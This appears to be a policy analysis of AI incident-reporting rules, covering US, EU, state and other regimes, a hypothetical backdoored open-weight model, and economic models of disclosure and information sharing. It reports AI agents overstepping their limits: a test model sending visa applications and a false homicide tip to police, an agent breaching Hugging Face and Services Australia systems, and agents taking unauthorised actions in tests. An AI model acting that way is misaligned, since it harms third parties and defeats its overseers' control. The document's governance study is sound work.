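On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its test model had sent visa applications to the State Department, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must report such incidents immediately. President Trump had created the task force five days earlier to coordinate AI policy. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios, says the task force considers reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the statement named no penalties. Such a statement can't create a legal duty by itself,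 so a company that ignored it would break no new rule, but it would risk its standing with a government that regulates it and buys from it.

A duty to report "immediately" also needs a defined starting point. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Hoefer, Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report, so a duty to report immediately on discovery would have shortened the delay by days at most.

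On 15 October, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to design a way for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. The assignment doesn't yet require any developer to use the system.

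The voluntary guidance of 16 October from NIST, the NSA and CISA devotes three of its ten practices to reporting. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should first meet its legal duties, including any to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the AI centres at NIST (CAISSI) and the NSA (SISC). These reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised.

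Under the guidance, a company should also notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including those the agent only used to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with their investigators. In the attack on Hugging Face, this group would have included the owners of the intermediate accounts. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that companies set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents.

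These practices are not binding. National Law Review expects them to gain some force indirectly, because courts may use them to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably, and customers may write them into contracts. They give little guidance on reporting a poisoned model, though, because the agencies' definition of a control incident largely leaves out the actions of a backdoored model. The developer would have to use CISA's ordinary cybersecurity channel, whose form, as described earlier, is better suited to reporting an intrusion than altered weights.

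NIST may fill this gap. In a report announced on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it plans to revise its main guide to cybersecurity incidents and examine information sharing. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the related guidance would cover training data, models and the AI supply chain. This guidance would also be voluntary for private companies.

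**12 November: progress without a rule.** Michael told the task force about progress towards national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to get banks, power companies and other critical infrastructure to come forward without fear of legal consequences. (A related November proposal to limit regulators' use of liability against AI companies that report, described in Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is part of the question of legal protection.)

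The newest step, on 3 December, concerns the voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Auditors may find incidents that a company has missed, but the published terms do not require anyone to report them to the government.

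Mandatory reporting could still follow. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, cited the visa applications in October to explain why the task force was considering a requirement, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The task force has 120 days to finish its work, which gives a deadline of 1 February 2027 if counted from its creation. Stan counts from the first meeting, which gives 12 February.

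### Bills that would replace state rules

Congress is considering several proposals. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) describes two from 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require advanced developers to report incidents, manage risks and undergo independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers what happens after the government learns of a danger. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down, and would allow federal officials to intervene in an emergency.

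Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that covered developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The policy framework behind the draft covers only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Many developers whose open-weight models are used in hospitals would fall below these thresholds.

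The draft would also require outside evaluators registered with the department to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. Evaluators have less reason than developers to delay a report, although they depend on developers for work. But the wording suggests a short list of very grave dangers, which probably would not include a backdoor that affects one kind of medical summary.

The federal proposals matter to the states because they could override state law. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress passed such a bill with a narrow definition of a major incident, California could lose both its existing reporting duty and the wider one that Newsom's report recommends. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty could also replace state rules or add to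 them, depending on whether the final text includes an override. The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown powers could likewise replace or add to the emergency authority that California is considering.

SB 53 also lets developers avoid duplicate reports without an override. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and violating it counts as violating SB 53. A voluntary federal document could therefore become enforceable in California against a company that had opted into it. The October practices look unsuitable because they exclude backdoored models and National Law Review lists no fixed deadline among them. Michael's national standards might qualify.

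### One backdoored model under each law

Suppose an intruder breaks into a large American developer on 1 March 2027 and plants a backdoor in a model just before the company publishes the weights. A bank and a hospital download the model from a public page. The developer discovers the tampering on Tuesday 1 June. It knows of no injury, and nobody has entered the bank's or the hospital's network.

The table assumes that the model exceeds the state and EU thresholds, that the developer also offers it in Europe, and that CISA's final CIRCIA rule follows the 2024 proposal and has taken effect. Each row applies only where the law it describes has jurisdiction. The table also includes the separate rules for banks.

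| Law or guidance | What the developer must do | What the hospital and the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing until the altered weights cause death or injury; then tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Nothing; either may file a report as a member of the public |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing until there is an injury; then tell the state's AI office within 72 hours | Nothing |
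| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Tell the AI Office without undue delay; by 6 June if it has signed the Code | Nothing yet; from December 2027, tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents in high-risk uses |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Probably tell CISA by 4 June, because the intruder corrupted data on its own systems | Tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the model has done substantial damage; probably nothing while the backdoor is dormant |
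| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Probably nothing for a bare file of weights; if it sells software containing the model, warn the authorities by 2 June and inform users | Nothing as users |
| EU NIS2 | Nothing for the model itself, unless the developer also runs a covered service that the incident affects | The hospital warns its national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and reports more fully within 72 |
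| Bank rules | Usually nothing without a service contract | In the EU, the bank tells its regulator within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; in the US, within 36 hours of finding a serious disruption |
| US securities rule | If listed, file publicly within four business days of deciding that the incident is material: 7 June if it decides on the day of discovery | The same, if listed |
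| UK NIS Regulations | Nothing | The hospital tells its regulator within 72 hours if the incident significantly affects the continuity of care |
| Chinese incident measures | If it operates a network in China, report a relatively serious incident within four hours | The same, or within one hour for critical infrastructure |
| US statement and practices of October 2026 | The White House expects immediate disclosure, with no stated penalty; the voluntary practices largely exclude backdoored models | Nothing |

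Nothing in the table clearly requires the developer to tell the bank or the hospital. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, but only if the model is part of a software product. The developer might satisfy every deadline by writing to CISA on 4 June and the AI Office on 6 June. The bank and the hospital would then hear about the backdoor only if those authorities told them or the developer chose to publish a warning, because a public download page doesn't come with a contract that requires notice. The users' own deadlines start only when they learn that something is wrong.

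The result is worse if the attacker put poisoned text on web pages that the developer used for training, without breaking in. The developer would probably not have to report this to CISA, since nobody had tampered with its systems, and the Code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach might not apply. An American developer could then know that it had published a backdoored model and have no clear duty to tell anyone until someone suffered harm.

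An injury wouldn't necessarily start the state deadlines either. Suppose the original break-in did happen, and in April a patient had a severe reaction to a drug because the assistant had left an allergy out of a summary. The hospital recorded it as an ordinary mistake. On 1 June the developer knows about the altered weights but hasn't heard about the patient, and the hospital doesn't know the weights were altered. SB 53's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, which requires knowing both facts. Neither organisation has discovered one until they compare what they know, and neither is legally required to start that conversation.

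## Should disclosure be required?

An American developer that knows it has published a backdoored model may have no clear duty to tell anyone until somebody is hurt. Developers have similar freedom when an agent breaks out of a test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies as still deciding how, when and what to report. Some governments want to change this. Australia has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider requiring companies to report AI incidents within set times, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The review followed the June incident in which an OpenAI agent reached data at Services Australia and in three other systems.

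"Disclosure" could mean a confidential report to an authority, a warning to users or a public announcement. Most arguments for a duty to disclose support the first two, while most objections concern public announcements. The evidence best supports a narrow duty under which a supplier that knows it has passed on a tampered component must tell an authority in confidence and warn the users.

### Harm to people who cannot see it

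A developer that keeps an attack quiet bears only part of the resulting cost. Suppose a warning would cost the developer $2 million in business but save each of 300 hospitals $50,000 in repairs and losses from bad summaries. The hospitals would save $15 million in total, but a developer that considers only its own finances would stay silent. The hospitals can't offer to pay for the warning because they don't know about the attack.

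Suppliers often warn people voluntarily. PyTorch's and LiteLLM's maintainers did so within about a day, but in both cases the maintainers were victims themselves and the malicious package was on a public index where anyone could find it. In 2023, OpenAI's executives chose not to tell the public about a break-in that nobody outside the company could see. Voluntary disclosure is least dependable when only the supplier knows about an incident, which is likely to be the case for a backdoor planted in its own model weights.

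This is an argument for telling the hospitals. It supports a report to an authority only if the authority passes the warning on.

### Reports that mean little apart

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

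In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence about one intrusion. A company in that position can't search for the other half without telling its competitors about its own trouble. An authority that receives both reports can match them without telling either company's competitors.

Voluntary reporting works poorly for matching related incidents at different companies, because both companies have to report. If each company reports half of its incidents, and they choose independently, both incidents in a matching pair are reported only a quarter of the time. At a 90% reporting rate, this rises to 81%.

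All this assumes that the authority has the budget to look for matches among the reports and act on them. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, found that a reporting duty is worth its cost only under optimistic assumptions about how well the authority learns from reports and spreads the lessons. They add that these assumptions lack empirical evidence.

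### Whether companies under-report

Incidents that companies hide are difficult to count. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) estimated underreporting among US listed companies by comparing attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack and by about 3.6% in the month an outsider exposed a withheld one. From these reactions, they estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

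The larger fall suggests that companies withheld the more serious attacks, which is bad for public safety. Some of the fall may instead reflect anger at the concealment, and the study can't include attacks that nobody exposed, but the overall pattern is still clear enough.

But these companies were already expected to tell investors about material attacks. The study is therefore evidence against relying on goodwill, and almost as much against relying on a duty that nobody checks. Recent AI incidents support the same conclusion. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI companies' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already require reports.

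### What breach-notification laws achieved

The last argument for requiring disclosure is that companies protect themselves better when they know they will have to admit a failure. The best evidence comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. California's law took effect in 2003 and most other states followed over the next few years, so researchers could compare states with a law to states that didn't yet have one.

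*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the effect of state disclosure laws using identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

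The true effect could be larger. A company that had to write to its customers in one state often wrote to all of them, so people in the comparison states benefited too. The letters may also have prompted complaints from victims who would otherwise not have noticed the theft. Even so, a 6.1% reduction is modest, and it doesn't show why thefts fell. The drop supports the argument about fear only if it happened because companies guarded data better, and it may instead have happened because people who received letters watched their accounts more closely.

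Breach notification laws did give companies one definite reason to improve their security. California's required notice only for unencrypted data, so a company could avoid sending an embarrassing letter by encrypting its files. Companies have no comparable precaution that makes a backdoor harmless once it has been distributed.

Evidence on the US securities rule is thinner. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed roughly the rule's first year and counted 75 disclosures by 48 companies. The number of disclosed incidents had risen by about 60%, but fewer than one disclosure in ten described a material impact, the rule's focus. Many companies seem to have filed as a precaution. In May 2024 the SEC's director of corporation finance asked companies to use a different heading for incidents they hadn't judged material. *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, a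 Delft thesis, separates a law's effect on the number of notifications from its later effects on society. The Paul Hastings figures cover only the number of notifications, and without a comparison group they can't show how much of the rise the rule caused.

How far do leaked records resemble tampered models? In one respect a warning should work better for models. A person whose details have leaked can't get them back and can only watch for fraud, while a hospital that hears about a bad model can switch it off that afternoon. In other respects the comparison is weaker:

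- A company that loses customer records has a list of the people to tell. The publisher of an open-weight model usually hasn't.
- A thief who takes records often leaves traces in access logs. A backdoor may leave none, so the company may never have anything to disclose.
- The Federal Trade Commission counts identity-theft complaints. Nobody counts harm from poisoned models, so a similar study of an AI law would have no outcome to measure.

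The 6.1% figure therefore can't be applied to AI supply chains, but it does show that requiring notice can reduce harm to third parties, which was not certain in advance.

### Too many reports, and reports that help attackers

CIRCIA's final rule is late partly because companies objected strongly to the 2024 proposal. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists four main complaints: the proposal covered too many companies, its definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports, it did little to align with other federal rules, and the reports would collect sensitive information from victims.

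In 2024, CISA estimated that it would receive 210,525 reports over its period of analysis. If they arrived evenly over eight years, the agency would get about 100 every working day. Software can compare server names and checksums across that many reports, but people can't investigate that many incidents, and a report of an AI supply-chain attack could easily sit unread among those about ransomware. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* notes that the duty would apply to the whole organisation, so incidents in non-critical parts of it would count too. Banks already report to their own regulators and listed companies to the SEC, so some of the reporting would be duplicated, and the people who write the reports are often the ones trying to expel the intruder.

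The objection that mandatory disclosure would produce too many reports is sound, but a narrower requirement can address much of it. For tampered models, the law could require a report only when there is firm evidence, such as a reproduced trigger phrase, and exempt unexplained scanner flags. It would then miss cases where such a flag was the only sign of real tampering.

Public disclosure can also help attackers, for instance by revealing the phrase that activates a backdoor. Defenders of ordinary software handle this by telling the maker first and publishing once a repair is ready, often after an agreed 90 days. But there may never be a repair for a backdoor, so waiting for one could delay disclosure indefinitely while the original attacker, who already knows the phrase, continues to use it. It is better to publish the file's checksum at once and withhold only the phrase.

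Confidential reports avoid that problem, but anyone who stole a collection of them could learn which companies have weaknesses, what they failed to detect and sometimes how to exploit those weaknesses. In January 2024 an intruder got into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the plans but warned the plants that it was possible. An authority can't guarantee that nobody will break in, but it can limit the damage by collecting less, deleting what it no longer needs and storing trigger phrases apart from company names.

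### Lawsuits, small suppliers and a reason not to look

An honest report may set out what failed, what the engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that the same account would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Companies prepare for this well before anyone asks for a report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, argues that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that they bury forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. It cites cyber insurance as a field where this already happens.

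A duty to report can make the problem worse, since a company may investigate less thoroughly or write a report that technically complies but reveals nothing. One remedy is to restrict the use of the report in court while leaving the company liable for what it did. The patient whose allergy disappeared from a summary could still sue and obtain the original logs, but couldn't use the company's candid report to the authority as evidence. If the company were also shielded from liability, the patient would go uncompensated so that others could learn from the incident.

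Cost matters most to small suppliers. CISA estimated the total cost to industry at $1.4 billion for 316,244 organisations, or about $4,400 each. A hospital group would hardly notice that, but a volunteer who maintains a popular library might give up the project if faced with a legal duty to report. CISA seems aware of this, since it asked in February 2026 how its criteria should treat open-source code and repositories. But exempting every small supplier would be a mistake, because a package with one maintainer can run on thousands of servers. The law could accept a public notice from the maintainer as full compliance and place the heavier reporting duties on companies that host the package or sell products containing it.

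A reporting duty that applies only to known backdoors also lets a company avoid reporting by not testing its models for them. SB 53 and the proposed CIRCIA rule both have this gap, because their deadlines start with discovery or reasonable belief.

*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a second model, in which companies divide their money between preventing breaches and detecting them. Companies with a duty to report spent too much on detection and too little on prevention, which is the opposite of the fear that they would avoid looking for breaches. This makes sense if an auditor can punish a company for a breach it missed. If the law punishes only companies that knowingly stay silent, the incentive to look disappears, so the law must also require them to test their AI models and keep logs.

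### When silence is cheaper

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Let *q* be the chance that somebody discovers the company's silence, *F* the penalty if they do, and *C* the net cost of reporting, which includes lost customers, legal exposure and staff time, minus any help the company gets in return. A company that cares only about money reports if

*q* × *F* > *C*.

With a 10% chance of discovery and a reporting cost of $2 million, the penalty must exceed $20 million.

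Laube and Böhme model this decision in more detail. Two companies each choose how much to spend on security, and a breach at one can spread to the other. A company's detection tools miss 20% of breaches, and the company decides whether to report the ones it finds. The authority uses the reports to advise other companies, which makes breaches less likely to spread. It also audits silent companies at random, and an audit always finds the breach. A company caught this way pays both the penalty and the cost of disclosure, since its breach is now known.

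With that last detail, silence costs *q* × (*F* + *C*) on average, so the company reports if *q* is at least *C* / (*C* + *F*). In the example, the necessary penalty falls from $20 million to $18 million. The table uses the same $2 million reporting cost throughout.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed, simple condition | Penalty needed if a company caught silent also pays the cost of disclosure |
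|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million | $38 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $18 million |
| 25% | $8 million | $6 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $2 million |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $100,000, a twentieth of the cost of reporting in the example. Under the simple condition, this penalty would be too small to induce reporting even if discovery were certain. Under Laube and Böhme's condition, the chance of discovery would have to reach two-thirds. Other jurisdictions may not state a penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions on serious incidents that set both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it.

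A company that hides an attack and is exposed loses some of its value, on top of any fine. Taking Amir, Levi and Livne's figures at face value, disclosure costs a company 0.7% of its value and exposure costs 3.6%, so staying silent costs less on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 19%. The real threshold is probably higher, because the withheld attacks seem to have been worse and would have cost more than 0.7% to disclose.

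Many companies obey the law without making this calculation, and large AI developers also want to stay on good terms with governments. OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. The calculation applies to companies that are tempted to keep quiet, and those are the ones legislators should worry about.

### Raising the chance of discovery

In Laube and Böhme's model, if reporting costs a company anything, no penalty will make it report unless there are audits. But audits are expensive. If the penalty, the disclosure cost and the direct cost of a breach are all equal, the authority has to audit half of all companies. Germany had roughly 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculate that it would have needed 40,000 audits.

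This result looks much less discouraging for a law aimed at the largest AI developers, because they are few enough for an authority to audit every one, which would be impossible with the 316,000 organisations that CIRCIA covers.

A bigger problem is the assumption that an audit finds every breach. Suppose an authority audits half of all model suppliers, finds half of the backdoors at those suppliers, and can prove in 40% of those cases that the supplier knew. Even this very active authority would have only a 10% chance of finding a given backdoor and proving that the supplier knew about it.

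A regulator could fine any supplier with an unreported backdoor, without proving that the supplier knew about it. But if the threat of a fine works, every supplier that knows about a backdoor reports it, and all the fines fall on suppliers that didn't know. Laube and Böhme treat this as a central weakness of reporting laws, since auditors can't tell whether a supplier hid a breach or didn't know about it. Such fines would be unfair for backdoors, because even specialists miss many of them.

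Employees can often tell whether a company knew about a breach it didn't report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concludes that a whistleblower programme works better if it pays rewards, protects people who come forward, lets them report anonymously, offers advice beforehand and has enough staff. Thirty chosen cases can't show how much such a programme would raise the chance of discovery, but they suggest that an employee may have proof of the company's knowledge, such as an email, that an auditor would struggle to find.

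Attackers occasionally expose companies that don't disclose breaches. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have attacked, hadn't disclosed the breach. The SEC's four-day rule wasn't yet in force, so the complaint had little legal weight, but it showed how an extortionist could use a reporting law to pressure a victim that hadn't already reported.

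Laube and Böhme find that a duty to report is most worthwhile when breaches spread easily, the burden of reporting is small, the authority uses the reports well, and companies detect most breaches. Breaches spread very easily in AI supply chains because one file can reach thousands of users. Companies miss most backdoors, though they are much better at detecting malicious code and stolen credentials. The burden of reporting and how well the authority uses the reports depend on how legislators design the system.

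### Confidential, staged and delayed

Making the first report confidential lowers *C*. Suppose most of the $2 million in the example comes from customers leaving after bad publicity, and a confidential report costs only $80,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time. With a 10% chance of discovery, California's $1 million maximum fine amounts to an expected penalty of $100,000, which is enough to make reporting cheaper than staying silent. Lowering the cost of reporting can do as much as multiplying the fine by twenty, and it is politically easier.

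A report that stays with the government doesn't help the hospital, so a confidential system also needs a rule for who warns users and when. The developer could explain the failure to the authority and give users only the file's checksum and an instruction to stop using the file. The developer would still lose some business because of that notice, so confidentiality can't eliminate *C*.

Letting companies report details in stages reduces the burden on responders. On the first day, a company might send only a contact, the checksum and any network addresses, then report the cause when it knows more. How much this helps depends on what the law requires afterwards. PwC notes that CISA interprets "promptly" under CIRCIA as within 24 hours for each substantial update, which could keep a company writing reports throughout its response.

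The contents of the first report also affect whether anyone can match it with others. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests protecting privacy by replacing narrative text with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide any one company, but acknowledges that this loses detail. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed a server name and stolen credentials to find their connection, which a category such as "unauthorised access by an AI agent" wouldn't have revealed. Keeping exact data in the confidential version and using broad categories in the published one would allow matching while protecting privacy.

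Publication can follow after a delay. A backdoor may never have a fix, so the delay should end on a set date, and someone outside the company should have to approve any extension. Otherwise the company could keep finding reasons to wait.

### Near misses and the aviation model

After the TWA crash, the US aviation regulator wanted pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots didn't trust it because it could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and NASA removes names before publishing anything. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

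Both mandatory and voluntary reports can be protected. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report certain events and also provides for voluntary reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the regulation as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act.

Aviation also separates investigators from regulators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. AI has nothing equivalent. GovAI notes that the investigations after the Hugging Face incident were voluntary and limited, and that EU rules don't require an independent investigation even when a developer has notified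 the authorities.

The comparison with aviation has limits that its supporters sometimes overlook. A developer can hide a poisoned model, whereas an airline crash is almost certain to be discovered. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the subject of a report may be enough to identify the company. Attackers will also read safety bulletins and change their methods in response, unlike a hazard such as bad weather. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) deliberately leaves out attacks by outsiders, so its lessons need the same caution here.

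The experts disagree most directly about whether reporting near misses should be compulsory. According to Hoefer, GovAI recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and encouraging candid, early reports. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better and warns that broad triggers for compulsory reporting could discourage companies from sharing early signs.

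The likely number of reports supports the Forum's position. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests a month would file about 820 reports. The Institute had switched off some safeguards, so ordinary testing should produce fewer, but a duty to report each one would still make the important cases hard to find.

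The OpenAI case supports GovAI's position. Three weeks before the company connected its agents to the break-in, its responders investigated an alert about the same kind of test and let the testing continue. Nothing required them to tell anyone outside the company. A voluntary channel would have helped only if they had recognised that the alert was worth sharing, and they did not.

A compromise would require developers to report a few kinds of near miss, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or a developer finding a working backdoor just before release. Developers could group repeated events into one report, and anything they file in good faith would be protected. Reporting other near misses could stay voluntary until there is evidence about which ones predict harm.

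Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small start of this kind on 28 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, interested countries would first agree on incident categories and on what to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. He pointed out that most safety information now comes from developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. If hospital staff catch a missing allergy before the patient gets the drug, that is a near miss, and most laws now in force don't require the hospital to disclose it.

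## Why companies share or withhold what they detect

A laboratory that blocks a malicious package before it does any damage usually doesn't have to report it to anyone. Its competitors could block the package the same day if they knew its name, but they learn the name only if the laboratory chooses to share it. That choice depends on the drawbacks of sharing for the laboratory and what it gets in return.

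### Ten laboratories with one detection each

Suppose ten AI laboratories each detect one piece of interference every quarter. Sharing a detection costs the laboratory that made it $300,000 in staff time, legal review and lost business. It saves each of the other nine $100,000, because they don't have to find the same interference themselves or clean up after it. These figures are invented for illustration.

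Each shared detection costs $300,000 and saves $900,000, a net gain of $600,000, but the finder gets none of the savings. The table shows one laboratory's results for a quarter.

| | The other nine share | The other nine withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **It shares** | Gains $600,000 | Loses $300,000 |
| **It withholds** | Gains $900,000 | Gains nothing |

Whatever the others do, the laboratory is $300,000 better off if it withholds. If all ten reason this way, nobody shares, and each forgoes the $600,000 it would have gained if everyone had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) uses a model of the same form. In its simplest version, every firm does better if all share than if none do, provided that the saving to each recipient exceeds the cost of sharing divided by the number of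 recipients. Here that threshold is about $33,000, well below the $100,000 that each recipient saves.

### When repetition is enough

The same laboratories face the same choice next quarter, which gives them a way to punish withholding. Suppose they expel any member that withholds, and it receives nothing from then on. A laboratory that withholds gains $900,000 once. A laboratory that shares gains $600,000 every quarter. If *d* is today's value of a dollar received next quarter, sharing pays when

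$600,000 / (1 − *d*) ≥ $900,000,

which means that *d* must be at least one third. Most companies are far more patient than that, since ordinary interest rates put *d* above 0.95 for a quarter. Even a 50% chance that the exchange closes before next quarter would leave it well above a third.

The threat of expulsion is also believable, because the other nine lose nothing by expelling a member that doesn't contribute, and they still gain $500,000 each per quarter by sharing among themselves.

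However, this calculation assumes that the others notice withholding at once. They may see no sign of a detection that a laboratory keeps to itself. Suppose the others catch and expel a laboratory that withholds with probability *p* each quarter, and mistakenly expel an honest one with probability *e*. If a new member replaces each one expelled, a laboratory does better by sharing when *d* is at least 1 / (1 + 2*p* − 3*e*).

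| Chance of catching a withholder each quarter | Value of *d* needed with no mistakes | Value of *d* needed if an honest laboratory has a 5% chance of expulsion each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.91 | Sharing never pays |

Patient companies can cope with weak monitoring, but weak monitoring combined with false accusations destroys the reason to share.

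Naghizadeh and Liu reach a more hopeful result. In their model, an independent rater publishes an imperfect judgement of whether each firm has been open, and sufficiently patient firms can then sustain nearly full sharing. The punishment can be milder than expulsion. In their two-firm example, a bad rating for one firm lowers its future gains and raises the other's. The rater is unnecessary if firms can tell each other whom they suspect. But the model assumes that an observer recognises concealment more than half the time, from evidence such as an undisclosed breach. A laboratory that quietly blocks an attack may leave no such evidence, so observers would probably recognise concealment much less often.

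### Unequal finders and rivals

Laboratories also differ in how many attacks they detect. Suppose one detects five a quarter while the others detect one each. If everyone shares, the laboratory that detects five spends $1.5 million and saves $900,000. It loses $600,000 every quarter, so sharing is not worthwhile for it, however long it is willing to wait. Yet its five detections save the others $4.5 million. The exchange will lose its most valuable member unless the others pay it to stay.

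Some detections overlap, a case Naghizadeh and Liu also consider. If nine laboratories have already described the same attack, the tenth report might save each recipient only $20,000, or $180,000 in total. Sharing that report costs $300,000, so the group is better off without it. A rule that every member must share everything could therefore waste money.

Rivalry adds another cost. If an attack damages a competitor, a laboratory that did not share a warning may win some of the competitor's customers. If sharing means giving up $20,000 of such business per rival, the cost of sharing rises from $300,000 to $480,000, and the required value of *d* rises from 0.33 to 0.53. At about $67,000 per rival, sharing is no longer profitable, however patient the company is.

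*Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (2026) models how firms share ordinary business information and finds that firms with higher costs are more reluctant to share, because their competitors can exploit what they reveal. They may still join in once several competitors have, to avoid being the only ones without the information. A smaller AI laboratory could similarly worry that sharing poisoned samples would reveal where it gets its training data.

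### Free-riding and competition in the early models

The ten laboratories make the same number of detections whether or not they share, but in practice a company that expects warnings from others may spend less on looking for attacks itself. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) studied this in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, using a model of two firms. Each firm chooses its security budget, and any knowledge it shares also protects the other. Sharing is free, and neither firm profits from the other's breaches. They left out rivalry to look for less obvious obstacles to sharing.

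In the simplest version of Gordon and colleagues' model, help from a partner replaces a firm's own spending. Take two firms that would each spend $10 million alone. If both share half of what they learn, each can spend $6.67 million and be as safe as before. If one firm then stops sharing, its partner has to go back to spending $10 million. The partner still shares half of what it learns, so the firm that stopped needs to spend only $5 million. Either firm can therefore save $1.67 million by withholding while the other shares, but if both withhold, both spend $10 million again. The researchers prove for a wider range of cases that, without added incentives, the only equilibrium is no sharing.

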